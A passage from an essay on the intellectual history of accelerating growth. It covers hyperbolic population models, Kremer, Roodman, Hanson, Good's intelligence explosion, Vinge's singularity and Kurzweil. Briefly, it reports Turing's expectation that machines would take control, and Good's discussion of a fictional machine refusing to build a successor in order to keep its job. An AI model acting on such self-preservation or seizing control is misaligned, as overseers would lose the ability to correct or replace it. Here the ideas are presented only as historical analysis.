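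The doubling times show the same break. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculated that, under the formula, population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. The mathematician Hart (2026), in *News just in*, points out that population actually took 48 years to go from two billion to four, and another 48 to reach eight billion in 2022. On a hyperbolic curve, the second doubling would have taken about 24 years. Hart calls this a slowdown to "merely exponential growth", but the growth rate rose during the first doubling and fell during most of the second, rather than staying constant.

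By the time the date arrived, many countries were worried about falling births instead. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, contrasted the forecast with this concern in South Korea, Japan and much of western Europe. *Science* published a retrospective to mark the date, "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark" (2026), in which the economist Javier Birchenall discussed the model's originality, successes and eventual failure. Rocha welcomed the retrospective for recovering a neglected paper, but complained that Birchenall had missed the humour.

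Cohen criticized von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation does leave this out, but von Foerster and his colleagues end the paper by urging people to have fewer children, and people did. Hart gives the world average as five births per woman in 1960 and 2.2 now, while annual births fell from 32 per thousand people to 16. This is almost exactly the change that von Foerster and his colleagues had called for. China and some other countries limited family size by law, but in most of the world births fell without a population control mechanism like the paper's "peoplo-stat".

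### Kremer's model of people and ideas

In "Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990" (1993), the economist Michael Kremer explained two thousand years of growth more precisely than the vague idea of a coalition against nature had. He combined Malthus's view of population with the assumption that every person has the same chance of inventing something.

Let p be the population, A the level of technology, and α a number between 0 and 1. The amount of land is fixed, so output is

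Y = A × p^α.

Because α is less than 1, extra people add less and less to output. Output per person is A × p^(α−1), which falls as the land gets more crowded. Kremer assumed, with Malthus, that people multiply whenever they have more than they need to live on, and that numbers fall whenever they have less. Income per person therefore stays at subsistence, and all technological progress goes into supporting more people. Solving for the population gives

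p = (A / subsistence income)^(1/(1−α)).

If α is two-thirds, the exponent is 3, and a doubling of technology supports eight times as many people.

Kremer then needed an equation for technology. If each person is equally likely to have an idea, twice as many people have twice as many ideas. Everyone can also use each one. Two farmers can't use the same plough at once, but any number of them can use the same design. So technology grows at a rate proportional to population:

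(dA/dt)/A = g × p.

Since population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, its growth rate is g × p/(1−α). This is von Foerster's equation with k = g/(1−α). Kremer derived the hyperbola from assumptions about farming and invention, whereas von Foerster, Mora and Amiot had mostly fitted it to the data.

Kremer first tested the model on estimates of world population going back a million years. Annual growth rates rose with population, by about half a percentage point for each additional billion people, which is close to the 0.55 points implied by the 1960 constants. The two studies drew on overlapping evidence, so this agreement is not independent confirmation. The high growth rates of recent centuries also strongly influence the result, and anything else that rose with population over that time, such as trade or literacy, would show much the same correlation.

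His other test avoids this problem because it compares places instead of dates. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off several inhabited regions from one another. They started with broadly similar technology, but the larger ones had more people and so should have produced more ideas. By around 1500, before sustained contact resumed, the larger regions should have had better technology and, on Malthus's reasoning, more people per square kilometre.

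| Region | Area (sq km) | People per sq km, about 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 million | 4.9 |
| Americas | 38 million | 0.4 |
| Australia | 7.7 million | 0.03 |
| Tasmania | 68,000 | 0.02–0.07 |
| Flinders Island | 1,300 | 0 |

The ordering matches Kremer's prediction, except that the range for Tasmania overlaps the figure for Australia. The population of Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, had died out thousands of years earlier. Tasmanians had neither the boomerang nor the spear-thrower, both of which mainland Australians used.

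Five regions are a small sample, however, and they differed in more than size. Eurasia had wheat, rice, horses and cattle, while Australia had almost no plants or animals suited to farming, and much of it is desert. These differences could have produced the same ordering even if the number of inventors had no effect. The comparison is still better evidence for Kremer's mechanism than the population curve, because the model could easily have failed it.

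### When ideas get harder to find

Kremer's basic equation assumes that a given number of people improve technology by the same percentage each year, however advanced it already is. Economists now often write the production of ideas in a more general form:

(dA/dt)/A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β).

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work, such as Ogburn's simultaneous inventions. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is one-half. The exponent β measures how much harder further progress becomes as technology advances. Kremer's basic version sets λ to 1 and β to 0, and counts everyone as a researcher.

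When λ is 1, each doubling of accumulated research makes technology double 1/β times in the long run. This number is the returns to research, r. If β is 2, for example, r is one-half, so doubling technology requires four times the accumulated research.

Growth can speed up even though ideas are getting harder to find. If β is 2, each doubling of technology makes the next 1% improvement four times as hard. Suppose that in a farming society the same doubling also supports eight times as many people. Eight times as many researchers then work on a problem four times as hard, so they make progress twice as fast. If the number of researchers had stayed the same, progress would have slowed to a quarter of its former rate. Whether growth accelerates therefore depends on both how much technology increases the number of researchers and how much harder it makes their research.

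### Roodman's random histories

Output is a better measure than population for modern times, because much of the gain from technology now goes into higher incomes. Roodman therefore fitted his model to the world output series that begins in 10,000 BCE. On a smooth hyperbolic curve through the data, output reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, a year before it becomes infinite. These figures imply that the growth rate roughly doubles whenever output quadruples, so it rises less steeply with output than it did with population in von Foerster's equation.

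History doesn't follow smooth curves, and Roodman suspected that randomness might make infinity avoidable. He adapted mathematics that economists use to price financial options, in which a quantity tends to grow but also undergoes continual random shocks. In his model, a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, while an early invention can bring the takeoff forward. Roodman ran the model thousands of times from 10,000 BCE. In one of twenty sample histories, output had already exploded by 3000 BCE, and in others it still had not by 5000 CE.

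Including randomness in the model did not remove the infinity. Starting from 10,000 BCE, the fitted model gave a chance of only one in 100 million that output would never reach infinity, and the median date for reaching it was 1527. Starting from actual output in 2019, the median date was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. That range accounts for randomness in history and uncertainty about the model's constants, but not for the possibility that the equation has the wrong form.

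Roodman also tested the form of the model by fitting it only to data up to a given date, simulating the next period many times, and checking where actual output fell among the results. If the model were right, actual output would have been equally likely to fall at any percentile. It was at the 95th percentile in 1820 and above the 90th in 1870 and 1913. If the model were right, three particular results would all be that high only about once in a thousand times. Since 1990, by contrast, four results have been low. On his smooth curve, output should have been growing by about 6% a year in 2019, but actual growth had averaged 3.7% a year since 2000.

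The model thus missed the two changes that matter most for a forecast, the sudden growth of the nineteenth century and the slowdown of the late twentieth. Roodman doesn't take 2047 literally. He points out that new ideas take time to spread, and that such delays keep output finite, though it could still become enormous. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse. He concluded that an economy with this kind of feedback is unstable, and that the range of possible futures is wide.

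He also quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who argue that a singularity in an equation foreshadows "an important transition or change of regime" in the real system. Von Hoerner had said much the same in 1975, when he predicted some drastic change within a few decades. Population growth did change drastically, but the change had begun in the 1960s, some sixty years before the singularity, so the equation's date did not predict when growth would change.

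### A smooth curve or a few jumps

In "Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes" (2000), the economist Robin Hanson described the same history without a singularity. He divided two million years into periods of steady exponential growth. The economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting, every 900 years with farming, and every 15 years with industry. Nearly all of the acceleration came during the transitions between periods.

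Hanson's curve never reaches infinity, but it allows for another jump in the growth rate. Farming multiplied the growth rate by more than 250, and industry by about 60. A future transition of similar size would shorten the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson took the pattern as weak evidence that such a transition might happen within a century. Two transitions are hardly enough to establish a pattern or to predict when a third would come.

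Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, questioned whether the data could support a smooth hyperbola. In the 2020 essay on which Roodman commented, he argued that population figures for the distant past are mostly guesswork. Without them, the main evidence for accelerating growth is the Industrial Revolution, which could have been a single jump after a long period of slow, roughly constant growth.

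Much depends on guesswork, as the choice of a population figure for 5000 BCE shows. Kremer and others used estimates of 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500. For 5000 BCE, published estimates range from about 5 million to 20 million.

| Period | Doubling time if there were 5 million people in 5000 BCE | Doubling time if there were 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 15,500 years | 2,150 years |
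| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 980 years | 1,620 years |
| 1–1500 CE | 1,130 years | 1,130 years |

With the estimate of 5 million, the doubling time drops once and then stays near a thousand years for six and a half millennia, as Hanson's farming period requires, while with 20 million it falls steadily from one period to the next, as hyperbolic growth requires. No census can settle which estimate is right, and more elaborate statistics can't help much if they start from the same estimates. *Global population*, which analyses figures from the end of the last ice age to 2023, reports several breaks in the growth pattern, including one at the fall of the Roman Empire, but all the early breaks depend on reconstructed numbers.

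Roodman replied that the exact shape of the curve matters less than whether growth tends to speed up as the economy gets larger. The early data are poor, but the growth rate has clearly risen, and Kremer's regional comparison is some evidence, separate from the population curve, that more people produce more ideas.

But a rise in the growth rate over the whole period doesn't show that the economy's size caused it. If growth came in jumps, a larger economy in 1400 might have grown no faster than a smaller one in 400, and whatever brought about farming and industry would have caused the acceleration. The reply therefore supports the claim that growth has sped up, but not the date of 2047, which requires the growth rate to follow output closely and continuously.

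### Why the curve broke

Whichever description of the earlier past is correct, population stopped following a hyperbola in the 1960s. In *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*, Lehman, Loberg and colleagues (2021) model the growth rate as r + sN, where N is population and r is a constant, not the returns to research. They found that s was positive for the 12,000 years up to the mid-1960s, so larger populations grew faster, and has been negative since, as in logistic growth. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* dates the change to about 1966.

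They connect the timing with changes in women's lives. Medicine and sanitation had reduced childhood deaths, so parents no longer needed as many births to be sure that some children would survive. New contraceptives gave women more control over pregnancy. More women took paid work, which made frequent births harder to manage, and people had reason to delay having children as education became more important. None of these changes was a shortage of food or space. In Malthus's theory, and in the farming part of Kremer's model, people have more surviving children as they become richer, but from the nineteenth century in some countries, and by the 1970s in most of the world, they had fewer.

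Kremer had allowed for this in a fuller version of his model, in which population growth rises with income while people are poor and falls once they are rich enough. Accelerating technology can then itself cause the transition to high incomes. A population can grow by only a few per cent a year, so when technology starts to advance too fast for population growth to keep up, income per person rises above subsistence, and as people get richer they eventually have smaller families.

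That broke the research feedback loop at the step where more output led to more people. Rich societies still invested their output, but they put more of it into machines. A tractor lets one farmer do the work of many, but it doesn't produce new ideas, as some of the people fed by extra harvests once did. In the idea-production equation, A kept rising but no longer increased L through births.

Governments and companies made up for part of the loss by turning a larger share of the population into researchers, so the number of scientists could keep doubling every fifteen or twenty years while population growth slowed. This kept technology advancing but did not make it accelerate. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues estimated that research effort in the United States had increased 23-fold since the 1930s, with no increase in the growth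 rate of productivity.

The equation gives that result when the number of researchers grows at a steady percentage rate. Progress settles at the pace where the extra researchers just offset the extra difficulty. If λ is 1 and β is 2, technology improves by 2% a year for as long as the number of researchers grows by 4% a year.

The share of people who do research cannot rise forever, and the population may soon stop growing. Hart cites projections that it will peak at about 10.3 billion late this century and then probably decline. If the number of researchers eventually fell by 1% a year, all research from then on would equal only 100 years of work at the level when the decline began. By the same equation, technology would approach a ceiling unless something other than population growth, such as AI, supplied new researchers.

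## From accelerating history to self-improving machines: von Neumann, Good and Vinge

Adams, Price and Toffler wrote about technology invented by people, and in Kremer's model technological progress accelerates only because better technology supports more people. Other writers, beginning with Samuel Butler in 1863, asked what would happen if machines did the thinking. The two subjects were mostly discussed separately until 1993, when Vernor Vinge began an essay with the acceleration of technology and went on to discuss machines that create better machines.

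### Ulam's recollection of von Neumann

John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing, died in February 1957. His friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled one of their conversations in a memoir, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). They discussed the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them.

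Ulam reported the conversation in only that one sentence. He described accelerating technology and a break in human affairs, but gave no date, growth rate or cause. He also did not mention thinking machines, although von Neumann spent his last years on the theory of automata and the workings of the nervous system. Ulam described that work three pages later without connecting it to the singularity. The wording is Ulam's, as he put quotation marks around other remarks by von Neumann, including a worry that people might lose their curiosity about science, but not around this one.

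In mathematics, a function near an essential singularity takes almost every possible value within any distance of the point, however small. By contrast, von Foerster's population formula simply grows without limit as its date approaches. Ulam also wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation", a method of extending a function beyond the region where it is known. This method cannot give a value at an essential singularity. Ulam and von Neumann may have used the term loosely, but if they meant it strictly, they had in mind a point that no study of the past could reach, and nothing had to become infinite.

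Von Neumann's 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?* suggests what kind of break he feared. He argued that the "accelerating industrial revolution" had reached an absolute limit of safety, though not of progress. For two centuries, industries and states had expanded into new territory as their technology grew more powerful, but by the mid-twentieth century they were running out of room. People's reactions and habits still set the pace of most activities, so faster technology had mainly widened the area each activity affected. Nuclear weapons were the clearest case. A crisis of this kind fits Ulam's sentence well and doesn't require intelligent machines.

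### Butler and Turing

Butler was an English writer farming sheep in New Zealand when he sent "Darwin among the Machines" to a Christchurch newspaper, four years after *On the Origin of Species*. He argued that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants ever had, and that people were creating their own successors by giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves. He noticed that machines already helped to make machines, but in his account people still decided which ones to keep and improve, much as farmers breed cattle. He ended by recommending that people destroy every machine immediately, though it is hard to tell how much of the letter was satire. Sandberg compares Butler's point to Vinge's later joke that computers will be as smart as humans "but only briefly".

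Alan Turing, who had set out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936, took up the subject in a 1951 lecture. He thought that once machines could think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*), and that people should eventually expect the machines to take control. His reasons were that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He expected them to improve by learning, and did not describe a machine that designs its successor.

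### Good's argument

I. J. Good had worked with Turing as a codebreaker during the Second World War. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), an IBM report based on a lecture he gave in December 1958, he discussed machines that learn to recognise shapes. Late in the report he added that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that "at this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur". Good gave the best-known version of the argument in a few lines of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). With one unstated step filled in, it runs as follows.

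1. People build an ultraintelligent machine, one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. People designed this machine, so it can design one better than itself.
5. Its successor can do the same, and so can each one after that. The result is an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.

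The second premise is hard to deny, and the argument depends mostly on the definition. A system that beat everyone at law, chess and mathematics but not at designing computers would not meet it. The definition also compares the machine with any one person, whereas thousands of engineers design a new computer, using methods that others took decades to develop. A machine could far surpass the best engineer alive and still be less capable than the industry that built it, in which case the fourth step fails. Copying the machine would close the gap if copies were cheap, but Good expected the first one to be extremely expensive. He thought simulating a whole brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars for each artificial neuron.

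Good knew that intelligent people rejected the first premise as pointless. The engineer B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that nobody needed to build a machine with the intelligence of a man, because making people in the usual way was easier. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money.

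Good gave his reason in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Reaching that of a human baby would then cost many times more, but going from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton would add only a small percentage. This is plausible as an observation about brains, but weaker as an argument about cost. If Newton's brain was nearly the same size and structure as his neighbours', the difference in intelligence may not have come from more hardware, and doubling a machine's budget might achieve little. Good himself raised the possibility that brains above a certain size become unmanageable, as businesses can.

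He also considered a case from a science fiction story, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because its replacement might put it out of work. He replied that the machine could instead improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

None of the five steps uses historical data on coal, patents, population or anything else. The argument would be no stronger or weaker if technology had stood still for a thousand years before someone built the machine. Good did use trends to guess when the machine might be built, but his guesses were poor. In 1962 he suggested 1978. In the 1965 paper he expected large computers to reach a billion pulses a second by 1980, but the Cray-1, a leading supercomputer of the time, ran at 80 million. He also thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before 2000. Because the argument does not depend on trends, these errors do not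 weaken it, and an accurate forecast of computer speeds would not have supported it.

### From better to explosively better

Even if every machine designs a better one, an explosion need not follow. Suppose a machine with a design ability of 100 takes a year to design its first successor, which has an ability of 110. The table shows what happens next under various assumptions, with the steps between machines smoothed out in every row but the first.

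| Each later successor | Ability after 5 years | After 10 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains half as much as the last, in a year | 119 | 120 | Never passes 120 |
| Is 10% better, but takes 10% longer to design | 150 | 200 | Gains 10 a year |
| Is 10% better and takes a year | 161 | 259 | Doubles every 7.3 years |
| Is 10% better and takes 9% less time to design | 183 | 1,100 | Infinite after 11 years |

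Good's premises hold in every row. The last three rows differ in how quickly the design work gets harder. In the fourth row it gets no harder, so a designer who is 10% better finishes the next 10% improvement sooner. In the third row each step is 10% harder than the one before, which exactly cancels the designer's improvement. In the second row each step is 21% harder, and growth is only linear. An explosion in the strict sense, with a rising growth rate, requires difficulty to increase more slowly than ability. Good gave no reason to think it does, and present-day models of self-improvement are largely attempts to measure how fast each increases.

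However, he used "explosive" in a less demanding sense, defining it in a note to the 1962 essay as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". A single large jump in speed would meet that definition. He expected electronic components to work about a million times as fast as neurons. If a machine's thinking sped up by the same factor, it would do a year's thinking in half a minute.

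Speed can also make up for increasing difficulty. If the first redesign in the second row took a day instead of a year, the machine's ability would double in ten days and reach 37 times its starting level within a year, although each step was harder than the last. Showing that self-improvement has diminishing returns therefore rules out infinite ability, but not a change fast enough to overwhelm people. Ruling that out also requires showing that each step takes a long time, for example because the machine has to wait for factories to make new chips or for experiments to finish. An editor added a similar note to Good's essay, warning that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time.

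### How Vinge joined the two subjects

Vinge came to the idea through fiction. His story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee whose intelligence experimenters raise to a human level. He first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, according to an interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, and wrote about the idea in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls that article "my first in-print fling at the Singularity".

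Vinge began his *Omni* article with intelligence, predicting that people would soon create minds greater than their own. History would then reach a turning point that nobody could see past, which he compared to the centre of a black hole. He wrote that a novelist setting a realistic story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress down, or readers would no longer be able to understand the world.

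In *Technological Singularity*, presented ten years later at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) began instead with the historical acceleration of technological progress, which he called the central feature of the century. He said it was bringing a change comparable to the rise of human life, caused by the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence. Because computer hardware had improved along "an amazingly steady curve" for decades, he expected such entities within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if they arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

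In the essay, Vinge bases his date on the hardware trend and his case for a runaway on Good's argument, which he quotes at length. Once greater intelligence drives progress, it can create still greater intelligence "on a still-shorter time scale". Vinge called this an "exponential runaway", but if each step brings the same percentage gain in less time than the last, growth is faster than exponential. The hardware trend was an ordinary exponential, so Vinge's date requires only that it continue steadily for a few decades, and does not depend on history having accelerated before.

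He did offer one argument from the past. Animals adapt mostly at the speed of natural selection, which tests each possibility on living creatures. People can imagine what would happen and discard the bad ideas, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speed would bring another change of the same kind. This argument resembles Hanson's list of growth modes more than a smooth curve. Like that list, it is weak evidence because it rests on few earlier cases, in this instance only one.

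Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s if nobody could automate hardware design, and he compared the result to the end of progress that Gunther Stent had forecast. On this view, the long acceleration of technology does not guarantee the Singularity and would not continue without it.

Vinge's essay also describes a route to the Singularity through intelligence amplification, in which people become more capable by working closely with computers and networks. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get the top score on any written intelligence test, and he expected amplification to be an easier road to superhuman ability than artificial intelligence. Accelerating change and the intelligence explosion are harder to separate on this route, because writing and printing had also made people more capable thinkers, and amplification would continue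 the feedback between people and their tools that Toffler had described. But people would still be part of the process, whereas Good's argument predicts rapid improvement because machines design better machines without them.

### Why Vinge thought prediction would fail

Forecasters usually extend trends, and trends depend on what people can do and are likely to do. Vinge argued that people would no longer make the discoveries after the Singularity. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted by Elon University, he called events past that point "completely unknowable".

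The claim that nobody can see past the Singularity depends on strongly superhuman minds, which would differ from people as people differ from dogs. Vinge called a mind weakly superhuman if it worked like a human one but faster. At a million times human speed, such a mind would live through about 2,700 years in a day, but people could still understand its conclusions if it took the time to explain them. Vinge thought that a dog's mind would not arrive at a human insight even if it ran at very high speed for a thousand years.

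In a talk at the Accelerating Change conference in September 2005, Vinge explained that he had borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics, where some regularity breaks down at a singularity, and from physics, where the rules change. The term did not require anything to become infinite. In his slides, he compared the Singularity with several other great changes, including Ulam's version, the notion that technical progress might become "incomprehensibly complex and rapid". He thought the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom was a closer comparison.

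In 1993 Vinge wrote that von Neumann appeared to be thinking of normal progress. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the Singularity, and without it there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". By this definition, technology could accelerate for another century without producing a Singularity, and one could begin during a period of slow progress if someone found a program that made existing computers superhumanly intelligent.

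### The 1998 symposium

Hanson asked 34 people, including Good and Stent, to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, though neither Good nor Stent was among them. Vinge answered each commenter, and Hanson (1998) published the exchange as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

Hanson's own comment disputed the idea that self-improvement must become explosive. An engineer who keeps making itself 1% smarter will reach infinity only if each 1% is as hard as the last, he argued, and people usually make the easiest improvements first. Schools, for example, teach the most valuable ideas early, and later years add less. His best example came from the computer industry. Better computers had made chip designers more productive for decades, but Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had not sped up. The design work had become harder at about the same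 pace as the designers became more productive, as in the third row of the table. One could reply that the human part of the team had stayed the same, so the example does not show what would happen if that part improved too.

The philosopher Max More helped found the extropian movement, which promoted using technology to radically improve human beings. He accepted that people would build machines of human intelligence but doubted that anything dramatic would follow quickly, and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He pointed out that cognitive scientists already had human-level intelligence and had not made people any smarter. This comparison is of limited use, because a brain surgeon cannot edit a mind and test the result in an afternoon, as a programmer can with software. His stronger objection was that a superintelligence would still need money, experiments and people's cooperation, and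 would mostly have to work at the speed of slower organisations.

Vinge noted in his replies that these critics objected most often to his claim of unpredictability, whereas those he had met before mostly doubted that machines would ever equal people. Hanson called the claim a mental block and observed that Vinge himself enjoyed thinking about what would come afterwards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people might predict a good deal from the goals they gave the machines. A forecaster who knew a superintelligence's goals might predict the outcome without following its reasoning, just as someone playing a much stronger chess player can't foresee the moves but can be fairly sure of the result. Vinge assumed some predictability in his own warnings, since he could hardly have preferred a slow transition to a sudden one if he had thought nothing could be known about where either would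 lead.

He partly conceded, writing that his intuition still favoured the strong claim but that over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. On that view, the part of a superhuman mind that made decisions might be no deeper than a person, with extraordinarily good intuition underneath. He fell back on two milder claims, that superhuman intelligence was plausible within years if progress continued, and that progress afterwards would be harder to understand than past advances. Neither claim requires a point beyond which the future can't be predicted.

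The futurist Alexander Chislenko raised a doubt about the whole literature on acceleration. People had first been excited by the population explosion and then by energy consumption, and both had slowed down. Next they were excited by expansion into space, but they turned to computing before that expansion had time to slow. He thought people naturally paid most attention to whatever was about to peak, and then saw all earlier history as leading up to it. Von Foerster's population curve and Toffler's travel speeds both fit this description. Vinge agreed that people do this, but thought computing was a special case because powerful computers might produce superhuman intelligence, while more energy or faster rockets would not. His reply depends entirely on that causal connection, which a rising curve could not establish.

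Vinge also described how he might be wrong. The effectiveness of software might grow only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so that each doubling of hardware added the same fixed amount. A millionfold improvement, or about twenty doublings, would then bring only twenty equal steps, and exponential progress in computers would yield linear progress in what they could do. He suggested watching how programmers built their largest systems. He would bet on this rule if they went on specifying every step, but thought the Singularity more likely if they turned to biological methods whose behaviour nobody fully determined in advance. Developers have since built the leading AI systems as artificial neural networks that learn from examples, which is the sign he told people to look for. Good, too, had expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

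### Who had read whom

Writers on thinking machines cited their predecessors. In a 1951 lecture, Turing mentioned *Erewhon*, the novel in which Butler developed the ideas from his newspaper letter. Good opened his 1962 essay with Turing's 1950 paper on whether a computer could think. Vinge quoted a 1965 paragraph by Good in his 1993 essay, and Yudkowsky later began his study of the economics of an intelligence explosion with the same paragraph. Good also gave some of the credit to science fiction, remarking that hardly anyone outside it had noticed the possibility of an explosion.

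Ulam's sentence was a late addition to this line of argument. For the idea of an explosive development, Good's 1962 essay cites a page in a statistical journal from 1951, seven years before the memoir appeared. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge said he looked for precursors when he wrote the NASA essay, about ten years after he had begun to use the word. By his account, he did not get the term from von Neumann, though he was recalling events from two decades earlier and may have misremembered. Later writers who quote Ulam before Good, as Sandberg does, are following the order of publication, which does not show that one idea led to the other.

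At least one chain of citations links the older historians of acceleration to Vinge. Stent acknowledged a debt to Henry Adams, and Vinge's 1993 essay cites Stent's *The Coming of the Golden Age*. Vinge took from the book a forecast that progress would end, together with Stent's concession that superhuman intelligence could prevent this. Adams's expectation of a limit therefore reached Vinge through Stent, and Vinge used it to describe what would happen if his own prediction was wrong.

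Good completed his first draft in April 1963 and revised it in May 1964, so he owed nothing to Toffler's *Horizon* article of 1965 or to *Future Shock*, published in 1970. In that book, Toffler wrote about lifelike robots at Disneyland and the prospect of joining human beings to machines. He also described OLIVER, a proposed computer assistant that would remember its owner's affairs and make minor decisions, as a way to relieve people who had too many choices. But his explanation of why change speeds up doesn't depend on a machine that designs its successor.

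Neither the 1993 essay nor the 2005 talk lists Toffler among its references, although both lists are long and include novels and short stories. The 2005 list does include a paper by Johansen and Sornette on finite-time singularities in population and economic data, and Vinge comments that it arrives at strangeness in the near future "from a very different direction". By 2005, then, he knew of the mathematical tradition that began with von Foerster and regarded it as separate from his own.

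Toffler could still have influenced Vinge indirectly. Science fiction writers read *Future Shock*, and John Brunner acknowledged that his novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) drew on it. Vinge also wrote science fiction and could have absorbed Toffler's ideas without reading him. But shared images are poor evidence of this. Both men compared technological change to an avalanche, but anyone might choose that image for something that starts small and cannot be stopped.

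Readers soon mixed the ideas together, even if Vinge hadn't. In a 1989 *Analog* story, Marc Stiegler credited the Singularity to Vinge but described it as a time when technology changes so fast that "the effort to keep up with the change will overwhelm us". That description is close to Toffler's definition of future shock and leaves out the superhuman intelligence that Vinge considered essential.

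## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the record

Vernor Vinge used the steady improvement of computer hardware only to guess when superhuman intelligence might arrive. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil treated it as one case of a general law that he applied to all technology and to the evolution of life before it. In his view, intelligent machines continue the acceleration that Adams and Toffler had described. His best evidence extended work by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had traced the falling cost of computing back to 1900.

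### Moravec's history of computing power

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised his estimate of the doubling time to two years. Moore's law can't be extended back past about 1958, because earlier computers had no integrated circuits. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec instead measured how much calculation a given sum of money would buy, so he could compare chips with vacuum tubes and mechanical calculators.

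Moravec wanted to know when a computer could match a human brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that in the early 1970s his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow even for simple stereo vision. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, joking that it would take "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

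Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina's. Robot vision programs needed about a billion instructions a second to detect edges and motion as well as the retina does. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put its equivalent at 10¹⁴ instructions a second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed in the 2020s. In early 2024, a graphics card costing about $1,000 could do roughly 5 × 10¹³ calculations a second at standard precision, and several times more at lower precision, so his hardware forecast was about right.

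Moravec's figures also suggest a rising growth rate. The speed of calculation rose a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940, and the amount of computation available at a given cost rose a millionfold from 1940 to 1980. That is about ten doublings in the first 40 years and twenty in the next, so the doubling time fell from four years to two. By his count it then fell to 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. But the economist William Nordhaus, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), found a major break in the trend around the Second World War. Some of the acceleration therefore came from a single change, the arrival of electronic computers. Robin Hanson similarly explained economic history by a few jumps.

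Cheaper computing did not always give researchers more computing power. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, wrote that the power available to AI programs stalled at about one million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990. Researchers had moved from ten-million-dollar supercomputers to ten-thousand-dollar workstations, and their shrinking budgets cancelled out the falling cost of computation.

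### The steps of Kurzweil's law

Kurzweil named the law in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and set it out more fully in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001).

1. Each stage of an evolutionary process supplies the tools for the next. Engineers, for example, use existing computers to design better ones.
2. Better tools speed up the work, so progress is exponential.
3. As a technology becomes more useful, people spend more on it, which makes the growth rate itself rise.
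4. Any particular method eventually reaches its limits and follows a logistic curve. A new method then takes over, and the overall growth continues.

Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and grouped them by five computing methods, which he called paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by 2001. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace flat ones.

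He also wrote the law as equations. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V because better computers help engineers learn. This gives

dW/dt = c × W,

which is ordinary exponential growth. He then added spending on computing, N, which also grows exponentially:

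dW/dt = c × N × W.

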